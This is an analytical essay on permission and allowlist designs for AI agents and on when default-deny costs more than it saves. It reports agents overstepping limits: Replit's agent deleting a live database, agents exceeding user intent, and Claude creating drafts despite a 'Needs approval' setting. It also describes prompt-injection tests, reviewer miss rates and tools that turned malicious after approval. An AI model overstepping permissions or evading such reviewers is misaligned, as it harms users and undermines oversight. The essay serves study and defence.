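The website policies give this argument limited support. A policy that approves one unsafe domain can still stop an attacker who doesn't know about the weakness. But most of the policies that Weichselbaum and colleagues examined also allowed scripts written directly into the page, so they wouldn't have stopped even a simple attack. A list with gaps therefore helps more when the gaps are harder to find.

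A block that can be bypassed still stops people who accept a refusal, but not those prepared to ignore the rule, who include most determined attackers. Workarounds can also make attacks harder to notice. If employees routinely use each other's accounts, an intruder who does the same won't stand out.

Whether a leaky list reduces harm overall depends on how many people go around it and how dangerous their workaround is. Let f be the share of blocked people who find another way, and k the risk of that other way compared with the risk of simply allowing what they asked for. If the rest give up, the list reduces harm only when

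f × k < 1

If 40% of employees go around a block on an AI tool, the list still reduces risk as long as using the tool through a personal account is less than two and a half times as risky as using it openly at work. The limit may often be lower. If the 43 people in the shadow security study who turned to unapproved practices were all among the 53 whose work had been blocked, then about 80% of those blocked found a way around, and the list would increase risk if the workaround were even 25% riskier. This calculation ignores the work lost by everyone who gave up, so a list that reduces risk may still do more harm than good.

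## Which designs lower the costs while keeping the protection?

People bypass an allowlist when their only other options are to wait or give up. A design that offers a quick and reasonably safe way to do the job removes much of that temptation. Most designs for AI agents help the user in this way, but few do much to help an unknown repair firm.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandboxed coding agent can typically change files in one project folder and connect to a few approved addresses, and the operating system blocks everything else. If planted text leads the agent to try to steal the user's passwords, the agent can't open the file that holds them or contact the attacker's server. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because the sandbox's limits don't depend on what the text says.

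Actions inside the sandbox can do so little harm that the software can usually let them run without asking. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, although the research on habituation gives some reason to expect it.

The drawback is that, according to Anthropic, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. In practice, a sandbox with network access has its own allowlist. The repair firm's booking server wouldn't be on it, so the agent would have to ask for permission or give up.

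The boundary can also be in the wrong place. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work. They also point out that users keep widening an agent's limits by clicking "always allow", and that no product they examined has a systematic way to narrow those limits again.

Sandboxes do help some newcomers. To try an unknown program that tidies spreadsheets, a company can give it copies of a few files and no network access. If the program is malicious, it can only spoil the copies. A booking tool can't work that way, because it has to send the customer's details to somebody else. A sandbox around the agent also wouldn't have protected ClawHub users who followed a skill's instructions and installed the malware themselves.

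### Automated reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip automated review because they change nothing or are easy to inspect later. A model reviews most other actions in up to two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it looks at it again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

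Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage lets through nearly all the harmless actions that the first would have blocked, but also some harmful ones. The 17% comes from 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

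In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix worth its drawbacks. Asking the user for permission would settle the question immediately, provided the user read the request.

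An attacker who can fool the agent might also fool the reviewer. Anthropic tries to prevent this by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not web pages, tool results or the agent's own explanations. Planted text therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve something. The disadvantage is that the reviewer can't tell whether an agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

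#### The later tests

In Anthropic's August 2026 comparison, the reviewer caught 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6%. The reviewer stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the reviewer had let through. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so an inattentive person adds almost nothing as a second check. The reviewer's catch rate also stayed level in long sessions, when people did worst.

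Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply to subtler ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though those figures include the attacks Anthropic used to improve the reviewer.

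Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without a reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Codex's automatic review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.0% with full access to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. An outside researcher later reported successful attacks on auto mode, so the zero in this test doesn't mean auto mode is safe from every attack.

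Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from everyday use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to normal work than the other tests, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs.

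A false-block rate of 0.4% also adds up over a long session. If the reviewer makes that mistake independently on each action, the chance of at least one false block in 26 actions is

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

At Gusto, the payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. False blocks alone could produce that rate if sessions typically include a couple of dozen actions, though Anthropic takes it as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". Users may hardly notice false blocks, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

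The reviewer probably reduces workarounds, because users no longer have to choose between constant approval requests and no checks. Garner Health, another customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and stopped relying on manually maintained lists of approved commands. In October Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. It still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

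Newcomers do a little better with an automated reviewer than with an allowlist, because the reviewer evaluates the action and doesn't require the recipient to have a track record. By default, though, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so the new repair firm still has a better chance if the developer asks for it by name. An administrator can add trusted services, but these will mostly be ones the company already uses.

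### Permission from what the user does

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed building permission into actions people already take. A phone's operating system would supply the camera button, and an app could place it on its own screen but couldn't press it. When the user tapped the button, the app would get access to the camera. The user wouldn't have to answer a separate permission prompt, and the app couldn't start taking pictures on its own.

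This is harder with an agent, because the user gives an instruction and then leaves the agent to work. There may be no tap when the agent needs permission, so the instruction has to serve as permission. If the developer pastes in the repair firm's web address and writes "book a repair with these people", the software could let the agent send the office's address and telephone number to that firm, for that task only. Progent's rules work in a similar way and greatly reduced successful attacks in tests.

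The repair firm doesn't need a record because the user has chosen it. A fraudulent firm could get the same permission, but it would receive only an address and a telephone number. The design doesn't help users find newcomers.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposals that let users have their own rules. They imagine a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. The same rule would stop one user from booking through a small specialist travel service, but would be too loose for another who never wants an agent to share a passport.

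Michael and Roesner identified three recurring aims in the 21 proposals. Twelve tried to keep the user's work low, eleven gave their rules a precise formal meaning, and twelve enforced their rules without leaving the decision to a model, but none did all three. The aims conflict because rules in ordinary language are easy to write but ambiguous, so a model has to interpret them. Wang and colleagues cite a test of a system called AgentSpec in which a model wrote the rules and produced only about 71% of those needed.

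Michael and Roesner think a system could achieve all three, since several proposals already combine two. One proposal, MiniScope, uses an optimisation program to find the smallest set of permissions that a task requires. Users also need to be able to change or withdraw a permission later, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow this. More control doesn't guarantee more protection, since people in Yan's experiment who wrote their own rules approved more overreach than those who decided every case.

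When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they mostly found that users had to choose between frequent permission requests and automatic decisions they had little control over. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which used a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

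In the Claude chatbot, they chose the setting "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude sometimes made one without asking. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from their instructions. A draft is fairly harmless, and the inference may have been right. But users who think they are approving every action have no reason to check for ones that went through without them. (These products change quickly, so some of the details may be out of date.)

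### Predicting the user's answer

If people tend to give the same answers, software could learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data, they chose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. A model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences.

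The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, but a program that approved everything would have scored about 69%, because that proportion of the answers in this test were "always share". With no earlier answers to learn from, the model scored 66.9%, slightly below approving everything, although it withheld most of the data that people wanted to keep private. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had answers to between one and four earlier tasks.

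When someone had chosen "never share", the model wrongly predicted "share" 15.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues could raise its overall accuracy to 94.4% by using only high-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests. A user who gets 100 requests a day would still have to answer about 74.

Everyday use would probably be harder than the test, which included only "always" and "never" answers and left out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. In those cases, people's answers presumably depend most on the circumstances.

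The model also learns people's choices, which may not be good for them. Participants often shared more than a task required. When they wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

A commercial version could make even worse decisions, because it would learn from whatever people clicked during a busy day. Wu and colleagues' participants answered 20 permission questions in a short session, with warnings to be careful. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, so a program that approved everything would predict their answers with 97% accuracy and catch no attacks. Once the program began answering for them, users would also see fewer requests and have fewer chances to correct it. Nobody has tested how serious this problem would be, but it seems hard to avoid if the training data includes approvals from tired users.

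One remedy would be for the program to learn only from answers people gave with some care, such as their answers to a few questions when they first set up the agent. Users should also be able to see and change what the program has learned. Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update a user's rules from past decisions with no way to prevent or reverse the update.

A user can't learn from a prediction whether a newcomer is honest. If the developer usually shares the office's address with booking tools, the software might share it with the new repair firm too. That would help a fraudulent firm as much as an honest one.

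### Trust that depends on conduct

With graduated trust, a newcomer starts with limited access and gets more as it behaves well. Greylisting in email and Android's limited accounts for hobbyists also offer something between refusal and full access. A company could let its agents book repairs under $200 from an unfamiliar firm, then raise the limit after several good jobs. The firm could build a track record without already having one, which is difficult under an ordinary allowlist.

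Cloudflare is moving towards judging agents by their conduct. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (Lee and Elmore) describes trust as a reputation that an agent builds over time. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that will keep checking whether Verified bots respect websites' instructions, including requests to slow down. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that bots that ignore these instructions will drop to a lower trust band, and that each customer will choose which bands to accept. Cloudflare hasn't set a date.

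Grading bots is better than a simple yes or no, but this plan starts with bots that are already Verified. Unverified bots are still blocked by default, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*. The plan therefore seems more useful for demoting bad bots than for admitting new ones. The announced checks also measure how politely a bot treats websites, but an agent could obey every request to slow down and still make fraudulent bookings.

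Another of Cloudflare's plans may help newcomers more. Lee and Elmore say that website owners will be able to put legitimate automated visitors in a queue instead of refusing them, with a release planned towards the end of 2026. A shopping agent that waits a few seconds can still buy something, and its developer has less reason to disguise it as a browser.

#### Cheap names and patient cheats

Graduated trust has the same weakness as other reputation systems when new names are cheap. Let c be the cost of a new name, and k the most that a cheat can gain with it before getting caught. Cheating under one new name after another pays whenever

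k > c

If a new agent can make $50 of fraudulent purchases and a new name costs $10, a cheat gains $40 with each name. A website could lower the spending limit for new agents, but an honest newcomer might then be unable to do anything useful. It could instead cap the total spending of all newcomers, but an attacker with a thousand names could use it up.

An attacker can also behave well until it has earned more access. The malicious email tool postmark-mcp worked properly for its first fifteen versions. Even a trusted agent therefore needs limits, so that it would lose more from being excluded than it could gain from abusing that trust once. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". It probably deters a large AI company, but an agent with few users has much less to lose.

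#### Borrowing the user's good record

A service might also admit an unfamiliar agent because its user has behaved well before. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes digital tokens that could let someone prove a good history with a service without revealing who they are. In June, Cloudflare announced a joint project with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge to develop anonymous tokens for people and authorised agents, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

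Websites have to decide which token issuers to trust. Cloudflare says new issuers have struggled under an earlier version of the technology because websites had no way to report whether an issuer's tokens were reliable. Tokens could therefore make access easier for new agents but leave new issuers struggling to gain websites' trust. Cloudflare also warns that websites could start to demand other kinds of proof, such as an Apple or Google account, which would exclude people who use neither.

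### Lists that anyone can publish

A newcomer refused by one list-keeper has a better chance if websites use several lists. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (October 2025) proposed a simple format for these lists: a text file of web addresses, each leading to the public keys a website needs to check an agent's signature. Anyone can publish a list, perhaps one for academic research or search, and a website can use as many as it likes. An agent can also supply a card with its operator's name and contact details, its purpose, and its expected number of requests.

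The format could also help small companies that run agents on a larger company's platform. Amazon wants each customer of its AgentCore platform to sign its own requests, so that websites can tell the customers apart. A website could then block one badly behaved customer without blocking the rest, which would avoid the problem small email senders have when they share an address with a spammer.

Adding lists gives every agent, honest or dishonest, more chances of admission. Suppose each of three lists includes 20% of honest newcomers and 2% of dishonest ones, and the list operators decide independently. A website that accepts agents from any of the lists will admit about 49% of the honest newcomers and 6% of the dishonest ones. If it required agents to appear on at least two lists, it would admit only about 10% of the honest newcomers.

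Cloudflare built a working demonstration for one kind of web server and offers its own list in the new format. It is much less certain that website owners would compare lists. Few of them blocked AI bots before Cloudflare offered a one-click setting, so most would probably accept whatever list came with their software. Competition between lists would then depend on the companies that choose the defaults.

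Shared lists may be more useful for tools. The forty offices near the repair firm could rely on a catalogue from a local trade association, which would check the firm's booking server once. GitHub Copilot already lets an administrator enter the address of a registry, so this would need little new technology. Somebody would have to pay for the checks, though, and the association might favour its own members.

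### Who benefits from each design?

Automated reviewers and predicted permissions save users many decisions but do almost nothing to help a newcomer show that it is honest. The same is true of sandboxes, except for tools that can work without sensitive data or a network connection. Permission tied to a task helps a newcomer that the user has already found. Of these designs, only graduated trust and competing lists let a newcomer build or borrow a reputation, and they have the least evidence behind them.

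| Design | Honest newcomers | Unread requests | Workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Helps only tools that can work in isolation | 84% fewer requests in Anthropic's internal use | Fewer reasons to skip checks, but users may widen the limits |
| Automated reviewer | Little help unless the user names the newcomer | Replaces most requests, but misses some harmful actions | Probably fewer, since users can work without constant requests |
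| Permission tied to a task | Helps once the user has chosen the newcomer | Fewer requests if the rules fit the task | Fewer if the rules fit, more if they block necessary steps |
| Predicted permission | No evidence of honesty | About a quarter fewer at 94.4% accuracy | Might reduce them, but untested |
| Graduated trust | Lets them earn a record, if the first level is open to them | Little direct effect | Less reason for agents to disguise themselves |
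| Competing lists | More chances of admission | Fewer if a shared list settles the question | Fewer if another list admits what people need |

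## When does default-deny cost more than it saves?

Suppose a list-keeper has to choose one policy for all newcomers of a certain kind, such as new booking tools. A share p of them is harmful. Admitting a harmful one causes an average loss L, and admitting an honest one brings an average benefit B. Admitting everybody is then worth, per newcomer,

(1 − p)B − pL

Refusing everybody is worth 0, since nobody gains or loses anything. Refusal is therefore the better policy when

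p > B / (B + L)

Suppose one newcomer in 100 is harmful, each honest newcomer brings in B = $10, and each harmful one costs L = $2,000. Averaged over all newcomers, the honest ones bring in $9.90 and the harmful ones cost $20, so admitting everyone loses $10.10 per newcomer. At these values of B and L, refusing everyone is better if more than about one newcomer in 201 is harmful.

The list-keeper could also pay somebody to check. If a reviewer has a catch rate s, wrongly refuses a share f of honest newcomers and costs c per review, the value is

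(1 − f)(1 − p)B − (1 − s)pL − c

| Policy | Value per newcomer |
|---|---|
| Refuse everybody | $0 |
| Admit everybody | −$10.10 |
| Inattentive reviewer (s = 13.6%, f = 0) | −$7.38 − c |
| Good reviewer (s = 89%, f = 0.4%) | $7.66 − c |

Refusing every newcomer is better than using the inattentive reviewer, even if reviews are free, but worse than using the good reviewer as long as a review costs less than $7.66. A free reviewer who never refused an honest newcomer would have to catch just over half of the harmful newcomers to do better than refusing everyone.

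The catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with human testers and its automated reviewer, and the 0.4% figure comes from an earlier test of that reviewer. All three tests used an agent's commands or other actions, not newcomers. Fraudulent newcomers are probably harder to recognize than dangerous commands, so the real catch rates are likely lower. The assumption that people never refuse an honest newcomer is also generous to human reviewers.

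### When is a review worth its cost?

If a review costs $1, the good reviewer is the best choice when between 0.06% and 3.9% of newcomers are harmful. Below that range it is better to admit everybody, and above it to refuse everybody. The inattentive reviewer is the best choice only between 0.37% and 0.52%. If a review by the inattentive reviewer costs more than about $1.35, it isn't worthwhile at any share of harmful newcomers, and the list-keeper should choose "allow" or "deny" instead of "ask".

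Doctors use the same mathematics to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's rule of treating when the probability of disease is above a threshold set by the benefits and harms of treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that when an imperfect test is available, there are two thresholds, and testing is worthwhile only if the probability of disease falls between them.

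Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, and did nothing, asked, or went ahead depending on that estimate. The thresholds could change with the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to somebody concentrating on other work, so LookOut should need to be more certain before opening one.

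A recent cost model for AI agents overestimates the benefit of human review because it assumes that a review removes all the harm from an action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. In the simplest version, people should review every action if the harm is greater than the cost, and none otherwise. But with a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected harm would have to be more than seven times the cost of a review to justify it. If errors can build on earlier errors, the model's best policy may be to review only some actions, such as about a fifth when the harm per action is a third of the review cost.

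*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every decision, because losses, review costs and reviewers' skill all vary. An agent that asks the same question before renaming a file as it does before sending money ignores these differences.

### Herley's argument about users' time

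The best-known argument that security can cost more than it saves is by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people are usually right to ignore security advice. Everybody who follows the advice pays for it in effort, but only the few who would have become victims benefit. The advice is worthwhile only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

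Herley applied this to the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which a fake site steals a password. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each spent ten hours sorting out the problem, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year to phishing. Reading addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long, even if it prevented every attack. Using twice the minimum wage, Herley valued one hour from each of the 180 million American adults online at a total of $2.6 billion.

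The same test is hard for permission requests to pass. A programmer who reads 100 requests a day at ten seconds each, 250 days a year, spends about 69 hours a year reading them. If the programmer catches 13.6% of the harmful actions, reading the requests saves time only if all the harmful actions together would otherwise waste more than about 510 hours a year.

Herley's weakest example is certificate warnings. Herley knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm, and treated practically all of them as false alarms. But the paper also points out that phishing sites avoid using certificates that would trigger a warning. The warnings may therefore have changed what attackers did, in which case their benefit wouldn't show up as users saved. (Herley did accept that certificates themselves were still necessary.)

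A list-keeper can make the same mistake with p. The share of harmful newcomers among applicants may be low only because the list is strict, and it could rise quickly once anybody can join. The only safe way to find out is probably to open the list a little, with low limits on what newcomers can do, and measure that share again.

### When the list-keeper gets little of the benefit

If a harmful newcomer causes a loss of only $200, with everything else as before, admitting everybody gains society $7.90 per newcomer ($9.90 − $2). But most of the benefit from an honest newcomer goes to its customers and to the newcomer itself. A list-keeper who receives a tenth of the benefit and bears the whole loss would lose about $1 per newcomer ($0.99 − $2), and so refuses to admit newcomers.

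Refusing newcomers is right for society only if the share who are harmful, p, is above 4.8%, but this list-keeper refuses whenever p is above 0.5%. Between those two figures, refusal is sensible for the list-keeper but bad for society as a whole. Better information about p wouldn't help, because the list-keeper isn't mistaken about it.

A market that earns money from each listing and pays nothing when a user is robbed has the opposite bias, because it gains by admitting everybody. The list-keeper's shares of the benefit and the loss need to be similar. If the list-keeper in the example received a tenth of the benefit and bore a tenth of the loss, it would gain 79 cents per newcomer and make the right decision.

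Herley found a similar problem with old security rules. Withdrawing one is like declassifying a document, "with all cost and no benefit to the person making the decision". The users who would save time have no say. An administrator deciding whether to remove a tool from a blocklist faces much the same incentives.

### Several gates in a row

The printer repair booking could fail at any of four lists. If each list independently admits 90% of honest newcomers, only about 66% (0.9⁴) pass all four. An honest newcomer therefore faces a false-block rate of about 34%, even though each list-keeper may think its own rate of 10% is acceptable.

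Four lists may still be worthwhile, because they also stop more harmful newcomers. Suppose each list admits half of the harmful newcomers. With the original loss of $2,000, and ignoring the cost of the reviews, one list is worth −$1.09 per newcomer and four are worth $5.25. Adding a fifth would slightly reduce the total. A single good reviewer is worth $7.66, more than any number of these mediocre ones.

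According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the economists Sah and Stiglitz found that hierarchies reject more good projects, while organisations in which any one of several people can approve a project accept more bad ones. Their model assumed that reviewers make errors independently, which is doubtful if several list-keepers use similar AI models to screen newcomers.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. They had 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Where they could estimate it, the correlation between the underlying judgments of open models from different families averaged about 0.6. Asking the same model several times brought almost no improvement.

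In the model, a correlation of 0.5 between the lists' errors would let about 20% of harmful newcomers through all four lists, instead of 6% if the errors were independent. About 74% of honest newcomers would pass, instead of 66%. The four lists would then be worth $3.34 per newcomer. So shared errors make a series of lists less harsh on honest newcomers but weaken its protection more.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found very little overlap in the skills flagged by ClawHub's three scanners. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. The scanners look for different things, so using all three should catch more harmful skills. But if ClawHub refused every skill that any of them flagged, a false alarm from any one scanner would be enough to block an honest publisher's skill.

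### What the model leaves out

Refusing a tool can lose money when people work around the refusal. Suppose 40% of the people who can't get a tool approved use it anyway through a personal account, where a harmful tool does twice as much damage. In the first example, refusal then loses 0.4 × ($40 − $9.90), or about $12 per newcomer, while admitting everybody loses $10.10 per newcomer.

**Lost competition** is harder to include in B because a few very successful newcomers may supply most of the benefit. If one newcomer in 1,000 is worth $9,000 and the rest are worth $1 each, the average is about $10. A list-keeper who looks only at typical cases will estimate B at $1 and set a rule about ten times too strict.

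Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence on this because it made launching an app more expensive, though it isn't a default-deny rule. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022) reports that after the law took effect, the number of new apps entering Google's app store fell by 47%, and the number that became successful fell by about 40%. If the law had deterred only the weak ideas, the number of successes would have fallen much less. It seems neither developers nor anyone else could tell in advance which apps would do well.

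*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the law reduced app use, and the benefit to consumers, by about a third in the long run, mainly because of apps that nobody launched. The apps that disappeared after the law had a combined market share of only about 3.3%. The estimate depends on the paper's model of the market and leaves out the value of better privacy.

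**Very large losses** can make L impossible to estimate from experience. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the mean loss was about 160 times the median, and 0.17% of events cost more than $1 billion. A list-keeper who has seen 50 ordinary incidents would probably greatly underestimate L.

A stable average loss may not even exist. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that events ten times larger are only five to seven times rarer. If that held without limit, each tenfold increase in size would add more to the average loss than the one before, and the average would be infinite. In practice something must limit the damage, and *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite average in complaints to the French police.

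Herley warned against judging advice by the worst case, which for phishing was 270 times worse than the average one. His warning is reasonable when the worst case is a wasted day or two, but it is bad advice for a company whose agent could leak its whole customer database. Where possible, the list-keeper should cap the loss, L, with a spending limit or a sandbox.

### Payments, public pages and tools

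**For payments**, a cap on the customer's losses matters more than a list of approved firms. Suppose an agent can pay an unknown firm $100 for a job, and the customer gains $10 by using it instead of a familiar firm. If the most the customer can lose is the $100, the agent should be free to pay unless more than 9% of such firms are fraudulent. If the agent hands over card details that a thief could use to spend $5,000, that limit falls to 0.2%.

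Liability rules also affect who wants a strict list. When Herley was writing, American customers who reported an unauthorised transfer within two days could lose at most $50, and many banks refunded everything. A bank in that position bears most of the loss and gets little of the benefit, so it will tend to refuse too many payments. But a payment a customer told an agent to make may not count as unauthorised, in which case the customer bears the loss and has good reason to be careful.

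Reading public pages is usually worth allowing, depending on how well the agent resists attacks. Suppose a new page is worth ten cents to the user, one in 1,000 contains a planted attack, and a successful attack costs $2,000. Allowing the agent to read new pages is worthwhile if fewer than about 5% of attacks succeed. Going by the tests that Anthropic commissioned, its latest models are under that limit even without automatic review, so they can read freely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is far over the limit without review and slightly over it with review.

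A determined attacker may succeed more often than the attacks in those tests did, because the testers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The $2,000 loss is easier to control than the success rate. If an agent has no private data and can't send or buy anything, a planted instruction can do little more than spoil its answer. At a loss of $5, reading would be worthwhile even if every attack succeeded. This favours default-allow for reading and default-deny for sending, as long as the agent can't leak private data in the web addresses it requests.

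**Installing tools** is the strongest case for default-deny, but the result is very sensitive to p. Koi found that 12% of skills on ClawHub were malicious in February. At that rate, with B = $10 and L = $2,000, admitting everything would lose about $230 per skill. By the end of May, ClawHub's automated review judged only 206 of 67,453 skills (0.31%) malicious, according to Koc and colleagues. At that rate, admitting everything would gain nearly $4 per skill.

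The lower figure doesn't show that ClawHub's checks are unnecessary, because they had presumably removed many malicious skills by then. The figure also depends on a language model's review. If that review missed another 130 malicious skills, refusal would again be the better policy.

The review also labelled 25,504 skills "suspicious", or 38% of the total. By the same formula, refusing all of them is worthwhile if more than about 127 are harmful, but nobody knows whether that many are. Koc and colleagues say that the scanner behind most of these labels often detects how much damage a skill could do rather than whether anyone intends harm. They plan to have people check a sample, which would be more useful here than another scanner.

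A tool can also change after approval. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August. Among the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or address without changing any identifier, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these changes were probably harmless, since even a rewritten description counted as a change. Servers with more stars from users were only slightly less likely to have a serious weakness, so popularity was little help in choosing a safe one.

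These 8,900 servers had published about five versions each in less than a year. If a good review costs $1 and the list-keeper repeats it for every version, the gain in the first example falls from $6.66 to $2.66. At $2 a review, refusing the tool would be better. The list-keeper could save money by reviewing only important changes, but the registry doesn't record what a server's tools do, so the agent's software would have to save the tool descriptions and compare them with those in each new version. That comparison would still miss a change made only in the code, as in postmark-mcp.
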